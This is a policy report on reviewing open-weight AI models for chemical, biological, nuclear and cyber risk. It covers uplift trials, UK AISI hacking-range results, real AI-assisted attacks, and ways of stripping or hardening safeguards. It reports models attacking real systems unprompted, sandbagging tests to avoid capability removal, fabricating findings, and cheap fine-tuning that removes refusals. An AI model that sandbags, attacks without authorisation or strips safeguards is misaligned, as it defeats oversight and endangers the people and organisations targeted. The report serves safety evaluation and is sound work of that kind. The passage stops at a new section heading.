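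The virology scores aren't directly comparable, because the closed models took a version with images and the open ones took a newer, text-only version. The other rows are more useful, although the scores come from different testers. Open-weight models are within a few points of these closed models on everyday laboratory questions but 20 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on rare specialist knowledge. If that pattern is real, withholding weights would reduce the help experts can get from downloadable models more than the help novices can get. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts the overall capability gap at around four months.

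On the pathogen test, the closed models of mid-2025 averaged 41% in the study by Zhang and colleagues, while all 13 of the open-weight models scored between 48% and 61%. Anyone can now download a model that does better on such questions than the ones participants in the laboratory trial probably used, so the trial's results may not apply to newer models. Nobody has yet published a laboratory trial of that size with the newer models, though Reflection AI says it has begun some laboratory work.

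Beating experts on a written test is a poor threshold for extra review because most capable models would meet it, so it wouldn't separate the dangerous ones from the rest. All 13 open-weight models beat experts on the pathogen test. Even a Meta model built for programming roughly matched the experts on that test and on the VCT, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026).

Tests that require the model to complete a task may be more informative. In one, an agent tries to design DNA orders that would get past the checks suppliers use to catch dangerous sequences. Kimi K3 scored 46% on average and Beam 28%, though the test used only ten sequences and nobody ordered any DNA. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol without trained refusals set the record on SecureBio's test of the same ability, using a known method that would be inconvenient in practice. The version OpenAI planned to release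 refused the task.

Most of the evidence on chemical weapons comes from multiple-choice questions. On a public set of 408 questions, the open-weight models scored between 59% and 78%, compared with 25% for guessing. The questions leave out the most sensitive material, and a good score doesn't show that a model could guide someone through making a weapon. No chemical study is comparable to the laboratory trial in biology, so claims that models do or don't help with chemical weapons deserve less confidence than similar claims about biological weapons.

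### How developers rate their models

Developers' ratings are more alarming than the trial results, partly because developers take precautions when they can't rule a danger out. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of these ratings. Anthropic kept its stricter protections on Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons. It judged that the model did not reach the next threshold, which covers helping experts make new biological weapons. Google put Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for biology and chemistry, and its *GPT-5.6 August update* gives two GPT-5.6 models the same rating.

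It is getting harder to show that a model is below a threshold. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Trials with novices can't settle this, because state programmes have trained staff. SecureBio's biologists thought GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help with sensitive research, but this was their impression, and there was no control group.

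Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", although Beam scored only about four points below GPT-5.5 on the pathogen test. The ratings differ partly because the companies use different baselines. Under its framework, OpenAI assesses how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021. Reflection AI compares Beam with other open-weight models, several of which are about as good, so both ratings can be correct. If a regulator put every "High" model in the top tier and every "Limited" model below it, the tiers would mostly reflect which baseline each developer chose.

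### Radiological weapons

Gupta and colleagues confirmed uplift only for radiological weapons. In the trial, 85 people planned without the model and 35 planned with it from the start. Later, 43 of the first group revised their plans with its help. Experts' lowest average estimates for the model-assisted plans were a 23% chance of leading to the use of a weapon and a 21% chance of causing at least 100 casualties.

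The test covered only written plans, so nobody had to obtain radioactive material, which governments license and track. The plans may also have improved more because such a weapon involves less difficult science than a biological one, so good written advice covers more of the job. Amazon retrained the model and updated its filters before release, and the model scored back below the thresholds in a second test. A developer planning to publish weights would have to get the same result from retraining alone, without filters.

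### Nuclear weapons

A terrorist group's main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is getting the uranium or plutonium. Basic design knowledge was a weaker barrier long before AI. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design in about three years. They did not have to make the material or build the device.

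The trial by Gupta and colleagues included 135 people in a nuclear scenario and found no confirmed uplift. The participants planned how to acquire and smuggle nuclear material but didn't have to design or build a weapon, so the trial didn't test whether a model could help with the engineering.

States are a different case because they can make their own nuclear material. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) argue that models could replace some of the scarce experts a secret programme needs, including experts in producing the material. Inspectors mostly watch for production because it requires large facilities, while the final work on a weapon may need only a small laboratory. If AI made production easier to hide, it would also weaken the main barrier to building a weapon.

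Allison and Herzog illustrate this with an index that subtracts the world's ability to detect a nuclear programme from a state's ability to hide one. They set detection at 50 and hiding at 20, so the index starts at minus 30, in favour of detection. It rises towards zero if AI helps states hide programmes faster than inspectors improve. They chose these numbers to compare scenarios, not to make a forecast, and they note that systematic research on language models and nuclear proliferation is scarce. Sceptics point out that states have often struggled to absorb new technology into nuclear programmes. Allison and Herzog reply that commercial AI is so common that states probably already have people who can use it. That is plausible, but no public trial has tested it.

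The law partly explains why there is so little evidence on how much models help with nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about designing nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out, unless the government declassifies it. A company may therefore be unable to tell whether its model's answer contains restricted information, and testers who do know can't publish the questions. The law's reach is unclear. In 1979 the government got a court order to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. No court has decided whether a model's weights could count as restricted information.

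Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which tests Claude models in a classified setting. In 2025 they built a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs that it could share outside the classified setting. Anthropic used the list to generate several hundred artificial conversations, so that it did not have to give the government its customers' real ones. The classifier flagged about 95% of the harmful artificial conversations and none of the harmless ones.

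Those figures measure how well the classifier recognises a topic, not how much Claude would help a weapons programme without it. The NNSA has not published its findings. The classifier also runs on Anthropic's servers, so the classified tests would be more useful for open weights, provided they were done before the weights were released.

### Whether they belong in the same tier

AI companies usually group all of these weapons under one heading, but a model's advice matters most where skill is the main barrier to making them. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* points out that this is truer of biological weapons than of nuclear weapons. Chemical and radiological weapons are somewhere in between.

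The possible harm differs between types of weapon even more than the evidence does. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that publishing one model would almost certainly lead to a radiological attack that killed 10 people, and that publishing another would add a 1 in 1,000 chance of an epidemic that killed a million. The expected number of deaths is about 10 for the first model and 1,000 for the second, although a trial would find clear uplift from the first and probably none from the second.

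It therefore makes more sense to put every capable model through one review with a separate standard for each kind of weapon than to set a single threshold for "CBRN uplift". The threshold for holding back weights should be lowest for biology, because the possible harm is greatest there and the best trial can't rule out a doubling of novices' success. For chemical and radiological weapons, reviewers could usually ask for retraining and a second test, and refuse publication only if the model failed again. For nuclear weapons, the NNSA needs to run a classified check of whether a model adds to what a state with its own scientists could do. Few companies could run such a check themselves, so the government would have to offer it to developers of open-weight models as well as to companies like Anthropic.

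## How much models help with cyber attacks

The evidence that models help attackers is much stronger for cyber attacks than for biological ones. In tests that UK AISI reported on December 1, 2026, two OpenAI models broke into a hardened company network without human help in every run they completed. In most known real attacks, however, AI only made familiar methods faster and cheaper.

### Why the US review began with cyber

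Cyber ability is the only trigger in the June order, which relies on the NSA's classified tests. The reasons are probably practical. Testers can closely imitate the real task by building a copy of a company's network, giving a model a goal and seeing whether it gets in. A dozen attacks would cost only about $2,000 at the median price in the December tests. By contrast, the largest laboratory trial in biology took eight weeks and was inconclusive.

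Cyber attacks also need no special materials. By June the danger had become real, because Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview in April.

### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 together with Project Glasswing, a joint effort with companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft to secure important software. The model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Many of the flaws were 10 or 20 years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. These findings are Anthropic's own, as quoted in the blog post *Claude Mythos & Cybersecurity* (2026).

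UK AISI's tests are better evidence, because UK AISI had no model to promote. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model had solved any puzzle at that level before April 2025. Each puzzle tests only one skill, so UK AISI also used a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which UK AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

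The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. Later models did better on harder networks.

| Simulated network | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small, weakly defended company) | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
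| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The results for the later version of Mythos Preview come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Its improvement on The Last Ones could be partly luck, since three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of 7% to 65%. Luck can't explain the results on Zero Energy, because twelve successes in twelve attempts imply a true rate of at least about 74% under those conditions, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

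Other measurements show fast progress too. UK AISI estimates the length of the longest cyber tasks that models can reliably complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the newer rate, the length would grow almost sixfold in a year, compared with nearly threefold at the older rate.

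Leaving hacking out of the training may not stop models from getting better at it. UK AISI thinks cyber skills are increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and working independently, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, a developer that only wants to publish a better programming model may also publish one that is better at hacking.

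### The December tests

UK AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy network with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. UK AISI had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in its earlier networks, but it left none in Zero Energy, according to its report *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The models had to find their own way to take control of the part of the network that held the fictional company's research. They succeeded partly by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen models do in its earlier networks.

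*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Even a petty criminal could afford attacks at these prices.

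Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. The network ran automated protection, but no security team was watching it. The testers had also switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than UK AISI had intended. The models still had no passwords, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold. The tests are therefore much better evidence that the models can move through a hardened network than that they can break into one from outside.

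Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker had fewer ways in but also less to search. UK AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might have improved them.

UK AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, so its results are a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do with a closed model. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to SecurityWeek. Users of an open-weight model could also switch off its safeguards, but no such model is known to have matched UK AISI's results, and Kimi K3 was far behind in July.

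None of this directly measures uplift, because UK AISI didn't compare people with and without a model. But a model that carries out the whole attack needs very little from its user. Someone with no chance of breaking into such a network alone would succeed nearly as often as the model does, while an expert might mostly save time. Both would still have to avoid getting caught and find a way to profit from the break-in, which the tests didn't cover.

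OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber, its highest level. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. UK AISI thinks its own results support the rating. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones.

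### Attacks on record

In 2025 Anthropic published two of the best-documented cases of attackers using an AI model. In August it reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in the second case, while people made a handful of important decisions. Claude sometimes exaggerated what it had found or made up passwords, so the attackers had to check its work.

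In the summer of 2026, models attacked real systems without anyone asking them to. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Separately, UK AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Martin (2026) writes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that the models got in by basic means in most such incidents that summer. These incidents show that models can attack real systems by themselves, but they are weak evidence of how much models help criminals.

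On November 24 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining security-testing software with "cheap, capable open models" or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The European Commission was reportedly among the victims. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the NCSC thought the tools gave attackers no abilities they couldn't already get. The main change was that attacks became faster, cheaper and more numerous. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly predicts that AI will change attackers' efficiency more than their aims.

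These attackers evidently didn't need a model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra, so a review of only the most capable models would have missed the ones they used. The public record also probably undercounts attacks that used open-weight models, because nobody has logs of their use like those Anthropic used to describe its two cases in detail. Investigators usually have to infer the model from what the attacker left behind.

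### The PHP flaws

The PHP flaws of October 2026 are the best-known case in which AI helped defenders first. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In 2024, researchers found several bugs in it that nobody knew how to exploit, so its maintainers didn't fix them. Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security* that a team at the security company Calif used AI in 2026 to turn the bugs into working attacks. The attacks, known as PHP2Shell, could have let outsiders take over an unprotected server.

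Calif reported the flaws to the PHP Foundation, which spent months quietly getting fixes to the largest hosting companies before publishing them on October 21. Many website operators took their sites offline that day. According to *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026), they did so as a precaution, and the shutdowns did not mean that anyone had hacked the sites.

OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026). The lead was too short to prevent every attack. Attackers first tried to exploit the flaws on October 17, four days before the public fixes, and began trying on a large scale soon after the fixes came out, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). Whittaker thinks the early attackers either stole the details or found the flaws independently.

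The feared mass break-ins did not follow. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*, described a huge rise in attempts but "limited success". But Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries, and reached a network connected to the US government.

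In December, Irei asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the security industry had overreacted. The small amount of damage can't answer that, because it would be expected both if the danger was exaggerated and if the early fixes worked. Whittaker attributes the limited damage to careful disclosure and also to luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. Many servers still lack the fixes.

The case also shows why AI creates more work for defenders. A bug that seemed harmless in 2024 was dangerous two years later because someone had a better tool for exploiting it. Maintainers of old software may now have to fix bugs they could once safely ignore. Whittaker notes that the PHP Foundation is receiving more bug reports while its number of contributors has stayed about the same.

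### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Supporters of open weights, including those who signed the industry letter of July, expect defenders to gain more than attackers from wide access, because defenders can scan their own code and fix it before anyone attacks. British government teams held weekly sessions using frontier AI to search public government code for flaws, according to DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026). Software makers also issued fixes at record rates over the summer.

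In September David Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, argued that attacks will probably grow while automated defences struggle to keep up, because attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. An attacker loses little if their AI crashes a stranger's server, but a hospital whose AI shuts down the wrong server may have to cancel operations, so it needs people to approve and test each change.

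Even if defenders find a flaw first, each copy of the software stays vulnerable until its owner installs the fix. Suppose a million servers share a flaw, the owners of 100,000 never install updates, and each week half of the others that are still vulnerable get the fix. The table shows how many servers are still vulnerable when attackers have a working attack, with and without large hosts fixing 600,000 of them before the announcement.

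| Time from announcement to a working attack | No early fixes | 600,000 servers fixed early |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | About 156,000 | About 119,000 |
| One day | About 915,000 | About 372,000 |

If AI cuts attackers' preparation from four weeks to one day and nobody gets the fix early, almost six times as many servers are exposed. Early fixes protect over 540,000 servers against the faster attackers, compared with about 37,000 against the slower ones. Faster fixes don't protect the 100,000 servers whose owners never update them. After the December tests, the NCSC advised organisations to connect less of their equipment to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

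By late September 2026, the evidence favoured the optimists, because fixes had reached record levels and attacks had not risen comparably. The rise in attacks that the NCSC reported in November fits Chismon's prediction better. But Chismon co-wrote the November report, so it isn't independent confirmation, and a few months of data can't settle a question about the long run. The NCSC expects worse, including AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*).

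Defenders' successes are also weaker evidence for open weights than they may seem. In Project Glasswing and the PHP case, selected defenders got a powerful tool or a fix before the public did. That supports giving defenders a head start, which a developer can't do if it releases the weights to everyone at once. For the same reason, UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. Wide access helps the small organisations that such programmes leave out, but only if they have staff who can act on what a model finds.

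Defenders need much longer to respond to a new pathogen than to a software flaw. The PHP Foundation had a fix ready on the day it announced the flaws, and anyone could copy it for free. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first fully tested vaccines about eleven months later, a record. It took nearly another year for half the world's people to get a first dose. A model that finds a software flaw can often write the fix too, but a vaccine needs clinical trials and manufacturing, which a model can't carry out. Delaying the release of weights by a few months could therefore give defenders time to fix a lot of important software, but it would rarely give them time to produce a vaccine.

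## Whether tests and safeguards work when the weights will be public

Tests can put an open-weight model in roughly the right tier if the testers first alter it as an attacker might. Developers will also want credit for the safeguards they build in, but safeguards deserve much less confidence, because researchers have found ways around every kind tried in open weights, in some cases for under $100. The most durable approach so far is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, but it does little against an attacker who can get that material elsewhere.

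### Turning a threshold into a pass mark

Most companies define dangerous abilities in words. Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, and nine of those policies set capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation nonprofit METR. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon. Microsoft separates "some assistance" from "a meaningful uplift". Two careful teams could easily disagree about whether the same test results cross these thresholds.

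Gupta and colleagues used a defined threshold instead of such phrases when they tested an unreleased Amazon model. They first defined the user, who for most of the weapons had passed at least one relevant college course but hadn't finished a degree in the subject. They then defined the threat, usually an attack meant to cause at least 100 casualties. Finally, they set four criteria, and the model exceeded the threshold for a type of weapon only if it met all four.

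| Criterion | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans improve significantly, by at least a tenth of the scale | No | No | Yes | No |
| Experts rate at least 10% of the model's instruction as expert-level | 69% | 19% | 68% | 26% |
| At least 70% of plans involve detailed technical instruction | 97.8% | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Estimated odds of success beat those of known past attempts | In part | No | Yes | No |

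The model met all four criteria only for radiological weapons. But it met both criteria about the quality of its instruction for every type of weapon, so a rule that required any one criterion would have flagged all four types. Under that rule, the same evidence could have put the model in a very different tier.

Requiring all four also puts the burden of proof on people who think the model is dangerous. That is reasonable for a closed model, which its developer can withdraw if the test missed something. For open weights, it makes more sense to ask the developer to rule the danger out. Suppose a model raises the average plan's score by 6 points out of 100, with a 95% confidence interval from minus 1 to 13. The model passes under the rule that Gupta and colleagues used, because nobody has confirmed a gain of 10 points. It would fail if the developer had to rule out a gain of 10 points, because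 the interval extends to 13.

The stricter rule requires larger trials. If scores typically vary by 25 points from person to person, a trial needs about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of clearing a model that gives no help. Gupta and colleagues had 35 to 49 people per weapon who planned with the model from the start.

### The attacker a test assumes

A test result also depends on who the testers assume will use the model. Zhang recommends that developers describe the attacker before testing, using six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. In the Amazon trial, participants mostly planned as a lone attacker with $7,500. A developer that publishes weights also has to consider much better-equipped attackers, because it can't add protections later.

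Meta assumed a fairly weak attacker when it assessed Code World Model (CWM), a programming model with 32 billion parameters. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 2026) compares CWM with three open-weight models that people could already download. On the hacking tests, each model got ten attempts at every challenge.

| Test | CWM | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
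| Professional hacking puzzles solved, of 40 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Practice machines fully hacked, of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta's private hacking challenges solved, of 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Questions on hazardous cyber knowledge | 63.6% | 70.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% |

CWM also did no better than the other models on biology and chemistry. Meta concluded that CWM added no frontier risk beyond what already existed, rated its risk "moderate" and published the weights.

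Meta didn't test what CWM could do after malicious retraining because, it said, a likely attacker isn't an expert in developing language models. This is a weak reason because one expert can retrain a model and share the result with everyone else. Meta noticed that models sometimes described a solution in general terms instead of carrying it out, perhaps because of their safety training. Retraining might have removed that tendency and raised the scores. Meta said it intends to explore such retraining in future evaluations.

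Two models with equal scores can also differ in how easy they are to run. At four bits per parameter, CWM takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card, while Qwen3-Coder, with 480 billion parameters, takes up 240 gigabytes. A small model that only matches a large one can still give more people access to an ability.

Meta's decision was probably right anyway, because CWM solved only one of the twelve private challenges and stronger open-weight models were available by the date of the report. But the same method wouldn't be good enough for a model close to a dangerous level of capability, where a modest gain from retraining could move it into a higher risk tier.

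### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI had used a much tougher method in August 2025, before it published gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* explains that OpenAI's researchers assumed a skilled team that could spend at least $1 million on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. To simulate what that team might do, they trained one version to stop refusing requests, one to be as good as possible at biology with the help of a web browser, and one to solve hacking challenges.

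The first version refused almost nothing and was about as capable as before. The biology training made the biggest difference on a set of long written questions about biological threats. The retrained version beat the human experts' score on these questions, while the release version scored zero because it refused to answer. Testing only the release version would therefore have revealed almost nothing about how much it knew.

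The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, OpenAI's closed model, on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, it roughly matched o3 and scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528.

Training gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges improved its hacking very little. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and no version of the model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The model hadn't been refusing these tasks, so there were no refusals for the training to remove. Most of its failures came from ordinary mistakes, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too early.

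OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below its "High" threshold in both areas, so a retrained gpt-oss that was generally weaker than o3 was probably below it too. The researchers concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available, and their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

The study probably exaggerated how far gpt-oss was ahead of the other open-weight models, because OpenAI didn't retrain them. OpenAI also used fairly simple tools and small training sets, and it didn't put back the hazardous biology documents that it had filtered out of the original training data, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did.

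The result is also weak evidence about current models, because the best open-weight ones now roughly match GPT-5.5 on several biology tests, and OpenAI rates GPT-5.5 "High". The researchers warned that even small open models could reach "High" if progress continued. The method is still the best public example of how to test an open-weight model, but unfortunately, few developers have copied it. A small company may not be able to afford it without government help.

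### Extra attempts and hidden abilities

Attackers can also get better results from a model without retraining it, by trying repeatedly. A model that solves a puzzle 10% of the time will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time, if the attempts are independent. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching a downloaded program for flaws can make that many attempts, but one working on a live network would probably set off an alarm. Reviewers should look at scores for several numbers of attempts and decide which number fits the attack they are worried about.

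Only seven of the twelve company policies METR compared include a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities during testing. A low score from a company without such a commitment is hard to interpret.

Tests can also mislead because models can recognise them. In 2024 the safety organisation Apollo Research found that some models deliberately got arithmetic questions wrong after reading that a high score would lead their developers to remove that ability. A model that did the same on a weapons test would end up in too low a tier.

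Testers can also retrain a model by repeatedly rewarding correct answers, which makes it harder for the model to keep doing badly on purpose. This works best when a computer can check the answers, as with hacking puzzles. It is much less useful for finding out whether a model behaves well only when there are signs that it is being watched, because there is no correct answer to reward. Reviewers can therefore have more confidence in a test of what an open-weight model can do than in a test of how it will behave.

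### Refusals and tamper resistance

People have removed the refusals from many open-weight models and posted the altered versions online. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five versions of a Llama model with special defences. For every model, at least one method raised its score above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, while its score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than a tenth. Users can also weaken refusals by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless data.

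Researchers have spent several years looking for safeguards that survive this treatment. In an early attempt, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported a training method that withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, each a slight adjustment of the weights based on a small batch of examples. Other researchers later found that the method offered weak protection against fine-tuning and damaged the model's unrelated abilities. It was also one of the five defences that failed in Hossain and colleagues' tests.

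Independent attackers have broken supposedly resistant defences often enough to justify some suspicion of new claims. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that inventors often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while independent attackers have never needed more than several hundred to break the best defences. Inventors naturally test against the attacks they had in mind when they designed the defence.

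One of the newest methods has the same problem. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a way to train a model to stay safe after a long simulated attack. Reusing each simulated attack many times keeps the amount of computation practical. In the main experiment, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, attackers who had fine-tuned an ordinary safety-trained model got harmful answers to 56% of requests on one benchmark. The new method cut this to 18%.

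That reduction is for one set of attack data. With a second set, the method cut the rate from 70% to 37%, and with a third, only from 76% to 71%. An attacker can try all three and keep the version that works best, so the last result matters most when deciding whether to publish weights. The method is progress against careless or unlucky attackers, but it shouldn't change a model's tier.

### Leaving dangerous material out

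Refusals are weak partly because training a model to refuse leaves the knowledge in the model. Developers can instead try to keep the model from learning it in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. A keyword search, which takes little compute, picked out suspicious documents. In one version of the filter, a small AI model then reviewed some of them so that harmless biology could stay in.

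The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. Models trained on the rest did no better than chance on one test of threat-related biology, but did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. Filtering increased the computing required by less than 1%.

The filtered models also substantially resisted tampering through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. This was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the safeguards that the researchers added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly broke those safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

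Filtering fails when the user supplies the material that was removed. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models passages containing the answers, as a search tool might, the models did well. Adding a second safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

How much this matters is debatable. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right text could also read it without the model. But a novice may not understand a technical paper, and models are good at explaining them. The experiment can't settle the question, because the researchers chose questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the passage.

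The protection is also cheap to remove for anyone who has the data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in rented computing. The data could cost far more, since other researchers spent more than $200,000 building the harmless stand-in dataset for those experiments and its test questions, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Filtering therefore protects a model mainly by making an attacker find good training data, and only slightly by adding to the attacker's computing costs.

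Better filters may widen the gap between filtered and unfiltered models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge. Their largest filtered model was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models.

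The factor of 7,000 describes how much more slowly a model learns medicine when medical text is removed from its training data. An attacker who has medical texts can train the model on them directly and would face a much smaller obstacle. The largest model in the study had 1.8 billion parameters, about 1/1,500 as many as Kimi K3, so nobody knows whether the trend continues to that size.

Partial filtering of training data may have no effect. For gpt-oss, OpenAI removed some hazardous biology text and roughly halved several other biology datasets. The model then did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities whose data OpenAI hadn't halved.

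### Biological models

Filtering is harder to make work in specialised models of DNA and proteins. Their developers usually publish the weights, and some leave out data on certain viruses as a precaution. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) examined Evo 2, whose developers had left out such data. Further training brought back part of the missing knowledge. What the model learned about some viruses carried over quickly to their close relatives, but much less to more distant ones.

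Maiwald and colleagues, many of them at UK AISI, trained their own protein models with and without viral data so they could measure the effect of the filter. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their other abilities almost unchanged. But further training on the missing viral proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. This cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters.

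The cost rose with model size, and the researchers think it could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. I doubt that would stop a well-funded group.

If the cost of undoing the filter rose in proportion to model size, it would be about $8,000 for a model 100 times larger. Most of the relevant data is already public, unlike the material in *Deep Ignorance*, so an attacker wouldn't have to pay someone to assemble it.

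Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to restrict access to the models, or someone may need to restrict the data. Their results suggest that restricting data might help, because the models needed data from a particular family of viruses to become good at predicting its proteins. Given what Wei and colleagues found about close relatives, such a restriction would have to cover whole groups of related viruses. It would also come too late for data that people have already copied. These experiments measured how well models predict proteins, and nobody has worked out how that translates into a risk of harm.

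### Closed models fail too

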